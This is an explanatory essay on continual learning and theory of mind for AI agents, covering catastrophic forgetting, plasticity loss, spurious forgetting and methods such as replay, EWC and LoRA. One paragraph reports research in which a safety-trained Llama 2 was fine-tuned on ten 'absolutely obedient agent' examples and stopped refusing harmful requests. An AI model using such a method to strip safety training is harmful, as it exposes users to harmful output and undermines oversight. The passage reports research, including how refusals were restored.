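# Continual Learning and Theory of Mind in AI: Two Open Problems for General Autonomy

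## What would a machine need in order to learn on the job and understand the people around it?

Continual learning, or lifelong learning, is the ability to improve from a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and use them to explain and predict their behavior. Most people use both at work every day. Computer scientists have worked on continual learning since at least 1989, and psychologists have worked on theory of mind since the 1970s. Both subjects are now relevant to AI agents, which are systems, usually with a large language model at their core, that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions.

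An AI office manager in its sixth month at a firm of forty people might pay invoices, order supplies, book rooms and answer routine mail. A person who had done that job for six months would know things no manual contains: that one partner insists on seeing every invoice above a certain sum, that the supplier list marked "old" is the right one, and that deliveries go astray in the week of the local holiday. She would also know that the owner of the printing firm takes a written reminder as an accusation, but gets the job done by evening if she phones. She would have learned all of this by working there, but the fact about the owner concerns another person's mind, and it helps only if she remembers it before sending a written reminder.

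### What stays fixed in a deployed model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large number of connected simple units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's output is useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes this process in plain terms. Developers train the model in large blocks before release, first on an enormous body of text and then with further adjustments to make it behave as they want.

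The weights stay frozen after release, or deployment, so a user's praise or corrections don't change them. Freezing them has advantages. Transformer points out that if a model updated on everyone's feedback, malicious users could talk it into racism. It also reports computer scientist Yejin Choi's worry that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning afterward.

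With frozen weights, a model behaves like a mathematical function. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write it as $f(p) \rightarrow a$, where a prompt $p$ goes in and an answer $a$ comes out. The model retains nothing for the next call. Its context is what it can read in one call, measured in tokens (pieces of words). A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because ordinary software pastes the earlier turns into the context with each new message. The software around the model is called the harness, and van Duijn and colleagues define this type of agent as a model plus a harness. The harness assembles the context, runs the tools the model calls, stores notes, and repeats the cycle until the task ends.

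The office manager could keep the fact about the printer in two places. Training might have put it into the weights, but that is unlikely for a small printing firm the developers had never heard of. Otherwise, the harness can store a note and copy it into the context when a reminder is due. If the harness copies the wrong notes, the agent sends the email, and the result for the printer is the same as if there were no note.

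### An equation for learning on the job

One formula covers both places. It comes from Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of chained professional assignments for AI agents:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weights after $n$ updates, and $s_n$ is whatever the system retains outside them. In an agent, $s_n$ is the state of the harness, which consists of memories, stored procedures (developers call them skills) and other retained information. The experience $e_n$ includes records of actions and their results, rewards, corrections, and examples that others supplied. The procedure $U_n$ turns the old weights, the old state and the experience into new weights and a new state.

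Classical research on continual learning was about $\theta$. A network trained on one task after another, and the stored state played a supporting part, for instance as a stock of old examples or a set of estimates of which weights mattered most. An agent with a frozen model works the other way round, and the formula shrinks:

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

In its sixth month, the AI office manager still has the same weights it had on its first day, unless the vendor has replaced the model with a newer one. Everything it has learned from the firm is stored in files.

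The two routes have different drawbacks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's behaviour as a policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, which gives a probability to each possible output for weights $\theta$ and context $c$. Experience can affect later behaviour only by changing the weights or the context. A record in the context is ready for the very next task and needs no training, but old and new records must share a limited space, and reading them takes extra computation. A change to the weights takes up no context, but it requires more computation to make, and a change that helps with one task can damage performance on others. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when later training destroys a large part of what a network could do before. A machine that learns on the job needs both plasticity, the capacity to take in something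 new, and stability, the capacity to keep what it has learned.

The symbol $U$ covers decisions about which experience to keep, when to update, and what to do with outdated notes. Zhao and colleagues rank learners in five tiers by how much of this they do themselves. In the bottom tier, fixed rules determine all of these decisions. In the second, the agent makes them as it works within a given family of tasks, and checks what it has learned against feedback. In the third, it can do the same in an unfamiliar domain without a new procedure from its designers. The top two tiers concern research, first on problems set by others and then on problems the agent chooses. Zhao and colleagues place current products such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex in the bottom tier, with early signs of the second. An AI office manager would not need to do research, but it would have to decide for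 itself what to remember on ordinary days and cope with an unfamiliar domain when the firm opens a branch abroad.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described a similar standard in an interview with Transformer. He said a system with human-level learning would gather its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it faces, and learn new things without overwriting what it already knows.

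### Recall, adaptation, improvement and weight change

People use "memory" and "learning" to mean at least four different things, and much confusion about AI agents comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

| | In the office | What changes | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | The manager states what the printer charged in March | Nothing at the moment of asking; the record was there already | Ask the question |
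| Adapting within one session | After one correction, it writes the other nine letters in the house style | The context, until the session ends | Compare the letters before and after the correction |
| Improving across sessions | It runs the June delivery better because of what went wrong in March | Stored state, weights or both | Compare it with an identical system that starts fresh |
| Changing the weights | Possibly nothing that anyone notices | The numbers inside the model | Compare the numbers |

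Recall is easy to demonstrate and to overrate. Zhao and colleagues observe that tests of agent memory typically consist of questions about past interactions and don't measure whether the remembered material improves later work. The office manager could quote all the correspondence about the March delivery and still repeat the mistake.

Within a session, a model adapts through in-context learning, which means it does better because of examples or records in its context while its weights stay the same. If the harness saves nothing before the session closes, the next session starts with the same weights and the same saved state as the last one ($\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$ and $s_{n+1} = s_n$), and someone has to explain things like the house style again.

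Improvement across sessions is what an employer means by learning on the job, and it has a natural measure. Mirtaheri and colleagues arrange $N$ related tasks in a stream and score the system on each task before it can learn anything from that task. They average the scores and subtract the average of the same system without carried-over experience:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j, \qquad \Delta S = S - S_{\text{base}}$$

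where $p_j$ is the success rate on task $j$. The difference $\Delta S$ is the gain. The subtraction is needed because a strong model may do well in month six for reasons that have nothing to do with months one to five. A positive gain still leaves half of the definition unchecked, since the system may have lost abilities that the stream never called on. Mirtaheri and colleagues themselves keep their setting, in which an agent specialises in one environment, apart from traditional continual learning, whose central concern is the retention of general ability while the tasks change.

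Weight change is a mechanism that can make a system better or worse at its job, or make no difference. Sources disagree about what to call learning. An article in *Transformer* argues that learning is, at its core, the updating of weights, so a deployed model with a database of notes can't actually learn from its mistakes. The article likens such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Zhao and colleagues also count changes to the harness as continual learning, provided that they help with later work and preserve earlier abilities.

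The wider usage is better for judging a worker because it leaves open the disputed question of whether good notes can do what changed weights would do. If the definition required weight change, an agent with frozen weights would fail the test however well it ran the office. The comparison with *Memento* still has some force, because notes, like the man's tattoos, help only if the agent looks at them and reads them correctly.

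### Understanding the people in the building

*ToMBench* (2024), a collection of tests for language models, defines theory of mind as the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, intents, desires, emotions and knowledge, to oneself and others. This is the usual definition, which goes back to the psychologists Premack and Woodruff in 1978. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, stresses that attributing mental states should yield explanations as well as predictions. For example, software that extrapolates a pedestrian's path may predict it well without explaining why the pedestrian is crossing.

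A first-order belief is about the world, and a second-order belief is about someone's belief. Suppose a print shop moves a delivery from Thursday to Friday. Ben takes the call and emails Ana, but the email bounces and he doesn't notice. Ana still thinks the delivery is coming on Thursday, which is a false first-order belief. Ben thinks that Ana expects it on Friday, which is a second-order belief. An AI office manager that tracks only the true delivery date won't detect a problem. If it also tracks what Ana thinks, it can predict that she will wait on the wrong day. If it also tracks what Ben thinks Ana thinks, it can predict that he won't correct her, because he thinks she already knows, and that it has to write to Ana itself.

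Psychologists test for an understanding of first-order beliefs with the false-belief task, a story in which someone moves an object without its owner's knowledge, followed by the question where the owner will look for it. Answering such a question correctly is one thing and writing to Ana is another. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them functional theory of mind. They give each a measure. For the literal kind it is a distance between what the others did over $T$ steps and what the system predicted:

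$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{literal}} = \mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big)$$

The $a_t$ are the others' real actions and the $\hat a_t$ the predicted ones. The function $\phi$ fixes what to compare, which can be the bare actions or the beliefs and intentions behind them. For the functional kind the measure is regret, the reward that the system missed:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

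where $r_t$ is the reward it got at step $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ the reward it would have got from the best possible response to these particular people. Zero is a perfect score on both.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can predict its opponent perfectly and still play badly. Suppose an opponent plays rock a hundred times in a row, and a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who predicts rock every time has a literal loss of zero. If that player still spreads its own moves evenly over rock, paper and scissors, its wins and losses cancel out and it scores about 0. Playing paper every time would have scored 100, so its regret is about 100. Riemer and colleagues drew the distinction between predicting an opponent and responding well to it after seeing this pattern in language models.

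Neither measure requires a machine to have a mind, or even an explicit model of one. Riemer and colleagues use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, and they accept that a system could behave optimally without representing anybody's thoughts. That standard is sensible for an office, where the printer wants a phone call and doesn't care how the manager represents his feelings.

### Why working alone calls for both

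A system that only answers questions relies on its user for both abilities. The user knows the firm and puts the relevant facts into the question. She reads the draft of the reminder, remembers how the printer reacts to emails, and deletes it. A system that works without her has to do all of this itself, and its mistakes are more serious, because the printer will act on a poor email, while a poor draft only wastes a minute of her time. Transformer counts incremental learning as a large part of what makes human workers valuable. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that functional theory of mind matters most for agents, since their role is rarely to describe people from the outside.

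The two abilities also depend on each other. Cuzzolin's first principle is that a machine's theory of mind should update continually from experience, as a child's does over years of dealing with other people. He proposes that the machine start by using its own way of thinking to simulate strangers. On its first day, the office manager doesn't know the printer, so it would ask how it would take such a reminder itself, find nothing offensive in it, and misjudge the printer's reaction. By the sixth month it should predict that reaction better, provided that the harness saved what it learned. Riemer and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an engineering reason. Training a large model further for each user costs too much, so deployed models have to adapt to people in context, using the record of past dealings.

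Learning on the job also depends on understanding people. Much of the feedback in an office comes from people's reactions, few of which are explicit. A colleague's unusually short reply is a correction, but it can enter $e_n$ as one only if the system can tell that the colleague is annoyed, and at what.

Jobs differ in how much of this they require. Matching bank statements to invoices requires some knowledge of the firm but very little of its people. A self-contained programming task with automatic tests may require hardly any of either.

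### What "general-purpose automation" means

Broadly defined, general-purpose automation is AI that can do nearly all work at least as well as skilled people. A narrower definition excludes physical work. An office manager's job falls under both definitions, but a delivery driver's falls only under the broad one, so a forecast for one definition is of little use for the other without an assumption about robots. Forecasters also differ on how skilled the people in the comparison have to be.

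Definitions also differ in whether they refer to what a system can do when it arrives or to what it could learn to do. Transformer uses the second sense when it describes a single model that could learn every job in the digital world, and perhaps in the physical one if robotics keeps up. Under that definition, general-purpose automation requires continual learning by stipulation, so the requirement is not a discovery about bottlenecks. If the definition refers to skill on arrival, continual learning is only one possible means. Developers might try to train a model for every occupation in advance and keep it frozen, though it is hard to see how they would cover facts that exist only inside one firm.

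The unit of work also matters. A definition based on separate tasks with checkable results can leave out theory of mind almost entirely, because "send a reminder to the printer" is complete once the reminder has been sent. If the definition is based on whole jobs, it also has to account for what the printer does next.

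## Why does learning something new make a neural network forget?

The AI office manager keeps what it learns about the firm in files because its weights are frozen. If the vendor instead trained the model further on six months of the firm's letters and invoices, the model would probably write better letters for the firm, but it might also get worse at something nobody thought to check, such as reading a contract in French. This side effect comes from the way training changes weights.

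### Two weights and two tasks

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training software runs an example through the network, measures the error, and calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Each step is calculated only from the examples at hand, so it does not account for the effect on anything the network learned earlier.

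A model with two weights is enough to show the consequence. It takes two numbers as input and predicts

$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

If the error is half the squared distance between the prediction $\hat y$ and the target $y$, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(\hat y - y)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Both weights start at 0. Task A consists of one example, with input (1,1) and target 2. The prediction starts too low and both inputs are 1, so both weights rise equally until they reach (1,1) and the prediction is 2. Task B has input (1,0) and target 0. The model predicts 1, which is too high. The second input is 0, so $w_2$ doesn't move, and training lowers $w_1$ until the weights are (0,1). Task B now comes out right, but the prediction for task A has fallen from 2 to 1.

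The model had enough capacity for both tasks. Any weights that sum to 2 solve task A, and any weights with $w_1 = 0$ solve task B, so (0,2) solves both. Training on B stopped at (0,1) because B's error is already zero there. When a model lacks capacity, no weights solve every task. For example, if a task C had input (0,1) and target 0, then B and C together would force both weights to 0, while A needs them to sum to 2. The old task gets worse in both cases, but better training can fix this only when some weights solve every task.

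The damage that a step on B does to A depends on how much the two inputs overlap:

$$\Delta \hat y_A = -\eta\,(\hat y_B - y_B)\,(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

The last factor multiplies matching inputs and adds up the results, which here gives $1\cdot1 + 1\cdot0 = 1$. If the tasks used separate inputs, this factor would be 0 and training on B would not change the model's output for A. But a network also generalises through overlap. After training on A, the model predicted 1 for the input (1,0), which it had never received, and that prediction would have been correct if B's target had been 1.

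Alternating between the tasks solves the problem. Retraining on A moves the weights from (0,1) to (0.5,1.5), and retraining on B then moves them to (0,1.5). A's error is now 0.5 instead of 1, and it halves each time the model retrains on both tasks, as the weights approach (0,2). The model forgets because it never returns to the first task after learning the second.

### The experiment of 1989

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the problem to wide attention in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they trained a small network on 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding "twos" sums. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the ones sums dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth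 round the network got none of them right.

People forget much more slowly under similar conditions. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its memory of the old pairs again collapsed. Roger Ratcliff found the same in a series of other networks a year later. Before these studies, researchers knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but they tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

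McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff blamed forgetting on the network's single set of shared weights, which also allows it to generalise. The 1989 result doesn't transfer directly to language models, because McCloskey and Cohen's network started with no knowledge. French reports that McRae and Hetherington later eliminated catastrophic forgetting by pre-training a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned and disturbed it little. Language models are pre-trained extensively, so there was some reason to hope that they would avoid catastrophic forgetting.

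### Three numbers and what they miss

Researchers usually measure forgetting by training a system on $T$ tasks in sequence and testing it on all the tasks so far after each one. Let $a_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$. Average accuracy is the mean score at the end:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}$$

Forgetting compares each earlier task's final score with the best score the system ever had on it:

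$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i\le t<T} a_{t,i} - a_{T,i}\Big)$$

Backward transfer compares the final score with the score right after training on that task:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\big)$$

A positive value means learning later tasks improved performance on earlier ones. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, treats this improvement as a goal of the field, alongside preventing forgetting.

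Suppose a vendor trains a model on invoices, then bookings, then letters, and gets these accuracies:

| | Invoices | Bookings | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After invoices | 80% | – | – |
| After bookings | 90% | 85% | – |
| After letters | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Average accuracy is 80%. Forgetting is 12.5 points, the mean of a 20-point loss on invoices and a 5-point loss on bookings. Backward transfer is −7.5 points, because it compares the final invoice score with the original 80% rather than the later peak of 90%. A model that scored a steady 80% on every task would have the same average accuracy but no forgetting.

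None of these numbers shows whether the lost ability is erased or just inaccessible. French describes an older measure for this, called savings, which is the time a network needs to relearn the old material. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later work found other cases in which more of the old material was lost.

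### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. If the tasks are equally difficult, a decline in $a_{t,t}$, the score on each task right after training on it, shows that this is happening.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for this loss with a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell apart two of 1,000 image classes, so one task might use cats and houses and the next stop signs and school buses. Each had 1,200 training images, which the network went through 250 times, and 200 test images. The pairs came in random order, so the tasks did not get harder over time. A standard network trained with standard methods got up to 88%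 of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. The 2023 preprint of the same title reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

A second experiment excluded forgetting as an explanation. Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time and continuing to train on all the old ones. At each stage they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same images. Earlier training helped at first, but it started to hurt after 40 kinds, and at 100 the experienced network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using a common method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The task never changed, and the floor's friction stayed constant. The robot improved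 for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

Many units in these networks had become dormant, giving almost no output for any input. Gradient descent has trouble reviving such a unit. For example, a unit might output $wx$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every input $x$ is positive and $w$ has drifted to −0.5, the output is always 0. A slightly higher $w$ would still give 0, so the gradient is zero and $w$ doesn't change. Other units had become near-copies of one another, and in several experiments the weights had grown steadily larger. Keeping weights small reduced the problem, and so did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values. Plasticity loss is therefore avoidable in these networks. It is less clear why random changes help. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity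 Loss in Deep Continual Learning* distinguishes two contrasting types of plasticity loss.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the model in an office agent. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. They found that bigger networks still lost plasticity, but less of it, and that the loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. A vendor that updates a model a few times a year might never see this loss, while a model that updates itself every night for years is closer to the experiment's conditions.

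### Is a language model full, or badly trained?

The two-weight model forgot although it had room for both the old and the new material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked when this is also true of language models. They fine-tuned a model (trained an already trained model further) on something new while penalising any change in its predictions on text like its old training data. If the model can still learn the new material under this penalty, it had room for both, and if it can't, it lacked the room.

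Marek and colleagues trained small models with 6 million weights on mostly English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. One model had seen 20 tokens of text per weight before fine-tuning, which is close to the most efficient use of computing power in training. It improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Another had seen 17,000 tokens per weight and had nearly reached its storage capacity, so each improvement in Spanish made it worse at English. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, or at most about 3 megabytes for 6 million weights. Among models with equally good predictions before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less. But preserving the old predictions reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did, so most of the forgetting in these experiments came from the training rather than the models' size.

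Lower learning rates also caused less forgetting, but a rate one-tenth as large needed about ten times as many steps to reach the same result, and below a certain rate, lowering it further stopped helping. When Marek and colleagues mixed in old text (replay), they could use high learning rates with little forgetting. This result weakens the idea that stability and plasticity must trade off. In a model with spare capacity, the trade-off depended on whether training included any signal about what the model had learned earlier.

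Most of these models had at most 46 million weights, and most tests added only one new task. Only one experiment used a model with about a billion weights, which Marek and colleagues taught a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, and the penalty almost eliminated that drop, so this model still had room. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight because small models are cheap to run. These models are the most likely to be full, so a firm that picks one to save money may get an office manager that is harder to teach.

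### Abilities that survive out of reach

A model can also score poorly after new training even though the knowledge is still in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* using invented people, which let them control exactly what a model knew. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

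To see whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the answers in the test, so any correct answer had to come from knowledge that had survived. The model scored nearly 100% during the 150 steps in which its ordinary accuracy collapsed, and 96% even at the end of training on the new people. They concluded that the model had mostly lost its "task alignment", by which they mean the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. (The term has nothing to do with human values here.)

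The same can happen to a model's safety training. Zheng and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused every harmful request in a standard test, and fine-tuned it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. It then refused none. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Spurious forgetting thus takes little training to repair once someone notices it. Until then, it does the same harm as real forgetting, because users get wrong answers even if the right ones are still somewhere in the weights.

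In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out a mechanism for forgetting. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list (different cities, for instance). They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new people continued, even though that training never returned to the first group. Recall then declined slowly.

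Overlap explains the collapse, as in the two-weight example. Palit and colleagues represent the question about fact $i$ as a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is common to all questions, $e_i$ belongs to this one, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. Training on new facts then changes the network's internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact at a rate of roughly

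$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

with $\bar\delta$ the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together. If the new answers all come from one list, the shift pushes every answer towards that list, and the model starts giving the wrong people's cities. The old facts hardly move relative to one another, which is why the knowledge survives. A standard component of language models then reverses the shift. It rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves little space for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in their way too, and training undoes it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating, and those cause the lasting loss.

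When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from their model's outputs, the collapse disappeared. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on new facts and tested its recall of old ones. When the new facts paired invented people with random answers, recall collapsed and then recovered. When they paired real products with their manufacturers, recall didn't recover, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never removes it. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases. The explanation for the difference is tentative, since they studied only one pretrained model and the two sets of facts differ in other ways. If it holds, the regularities that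 help a model generalise from a firm's documents could also keep the model's older knowledge hidden.

### How the brain may divide the work

People learn new facts every day without forgetting how to do arithmetic. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the brain manages this with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a new experience quickly. It then repeatedly reinstates the memory in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each time, the neocortex's connections change a little, and these small changes add up to long-term memory. The theory fits the well-known finding that damage to the hippocampal system disrupts patients' recent memories but leaves old ones intact.

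The two systems learn at different speeds because they do different jobs. The neocortex finds what many experiences have in common, so its memories need to overlap. A large step for one experience would damage the memories of others, so it learns in small steps. The two-weight model reached (0,2) in a similar way, by alternating between A and B. The hippocampus can learn in one go because it keeps its memories more separate. French describes pairs of artificial networks that followed this plan and forgot gradually. In each pair, one network handled new material and the other handled long-term storage.

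Having both a hippocampus and a neocortex doesn't guarantee protection. French reports an experiment in which rats, which have both, learned that food came 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then that it came after 8 seconds, then 40 again. They switched back to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched from 40 to 8. According to French, one reasonable interpretation is that the 8-second training had wiped out what they learned first. Rats that learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly, so the order of learning seems to matter for rats too. Not all researchers accept the two-system theory, and French thought it far from obvious that two systems are the only solution. An AI agent with frozen weights and a folder of notes has something like the fast system, but nothing gradually moves the contents of the notes into the weights.

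### Is perfect continual learning possible?

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, approached the problem through mathematics. For each task $t$, let $\text{SAT}_t$ be the set of all weights that do the task well enough by some fixed standard. An optimal continual learner must always have weights that satisfy every task so far:

$$\theta_t \in \text{SAT}_1 \cap \text{SAT}_2 \cap \dots \cap \text{SAT}_t$$

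In the two-weight example, $\text{SAT}_A$ is the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and $\text{SAT}_B$ is the line $w_1 = 0$, and they cross at (0,2). Finding a point where such sets meet is at least as hard as deciding whether they meet. Knoblauch and colleagues use earlier results in geometry to argue that this decision is already very hard for flat-sided shapes in many dimensions, and that the sets for neural networks are at least as complicated. They conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

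Their second theorem says that an optimal learner generally needs perfect memory, meaning it must be able to reconstruct every kind of solution that is still consistent with past tasks. After task A, the two-weight learner must remember the whole line of solutions, not just the point (1,1), because if B's target had been 5, the joint solution would have been (5,−3). This can take little storage, since the single example "input (1,1), target 2" describes the entire line. Knoblauch and colleagues think the theorem explains why methods that store or recreate old examples had proved more reliable than methods that only penalise changes to important weights.

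The hardness result matters less in practice than its title suggests. It concerns a learner that must succeed on every possible sequence of tasks, even if the tasks are unrelated, whereas a firm's June invoices look much like its March invoices. Training a neural network on a single task is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers do it successfully all the time. The claim is even doubtful for one of the paper's own examples, a linear model that must keep each error below a limit. If all the old training examples are stored, those limits are linear inequalities, and linear programming, a standard technique, can find weights that satisfy them in polynomial time. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate solutions with guaranteed quality, and that as of 2020 nobody had tried to derive one for continual learning.

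## Which training methods reduce forgetting, and what do they leave unsolved?

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, is the simplest remedy. It moves the two-weight model's weights to (0,2), which solves both tasks. Marek and colleagues found that it also reduced forgetting in their language models.

Replay requires more training as experience accumulates. If a vendor trains the AI office manager on the firm's documents every month and rehearses all earlier months in full, December's training covers twelve months of documents, and the year's total is 78 months' worth instead of 12. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object to replay for this reason in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They add that a modern language model goes through many rounds of training, which makes it hard to choose old examples that preserve the results of every round. Developers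 can rehearse a small sample instead, but this doesn't directly protect abilities the sample misses, such as reading contracts in French. A firm that had to delete a former client's letters can't replay them at all.

### Penalties for changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, needs no old examples during later training. It keeps a copy of the weights from the end of task A, along with an estimate of how much each weight matters to A. Training on B then minimises

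$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i})^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the error on B, $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$, which comes from the Fisher information, measures how much the model's predictions on A change when weight $i$ changes slightly. The method is named for its effect, which is like tying each weight to its old value with a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

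In the two-weight model, both of A's inputs are 1, so both weights have importance 1. Training on A ended at (1,1). With $\lambda = 1$, training on B minimises

$$\tfrac12 w_1^2 + \tfrac12 (w_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (w_2-1)^2$$

The minimum is at (0.5, 1). The model now predicts 0.5 for B instead of 0, and 1.5 for A instead of 2, an error of 0.5 on each. With penalty strength $\lambda$, the error is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on B and $1/(1+\lambda)$ on A. These always add up to 1, so a stronger penalty reduces the error on the old task, A, only by increasing the error on the new task, B, by the same amount.

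The apparent trade-off between stability and plasticity comes from a simplification in the penalty. Task A only needs the weights to sum to 2, so $w_1$ can fall by 1 without increasing A's error if $w_2$ rises by 1. The usual penalty treats each weight separately, so it can't represent this. The full penalty includes the interactions between weights, and here it equals $\tfrac12 (w_1+w_2-2)^2$. Training with it reaches (0,2). In this simple model the full penalty is exactly A's error, so it has the same effect as replay without needing the example.

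The full penalty is impractical for real networks. A billion weights have a billion times a billion interactions, so practitioners use an approximation, such as keeping only the separate term for each weight. In a network with several layers, even the full penalty would be accurate only near the old weights, because the effect of each weight depends on the values of the others.

### Separate weights for new knowledge

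Another approach leaves the old weights alone and adds new ones. The two-weight model could stay at (1,1) and store a separate correction of −1 to $w_1$, for use only with task B. It would then get B right without getting worse at A. But something has to recognise each input as A or B and switch the correction on or off. If the correction stays on all the time, the weights are in effect (0,1), the same as after ordinary training.

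Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common way to add weights to a language model. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$, a large table of numbers, and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds, giving $W + BA$. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 32 have about 131,000 in total. A vendor could store a separate set of thin matrices, called an adapter, for each client and load it when that client's work comes in. Separate adapters keep one client's updates from affecting other clients, but an adapter that has to learn all of a client's lessons can still forget the earlier ones. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with LoRA forgot less than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but also learned less.

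Sparse memory finetuning stores each new fact in a small fraction of the model's memory weights. It requires a model in which a memory layer replaces one of the ordinary layers. The memory layer is a table with a million slots, each containing a key and a value. For each token, the layer runs four searches over the keys, takes the 32 best matches from each, and blends their values into its output. Most slots therefore don't affect any given prediction.

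Training only the slots that a new fact uses isn't enough, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues rank the slots with a formula from document search, where it finds words that are typical of one document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

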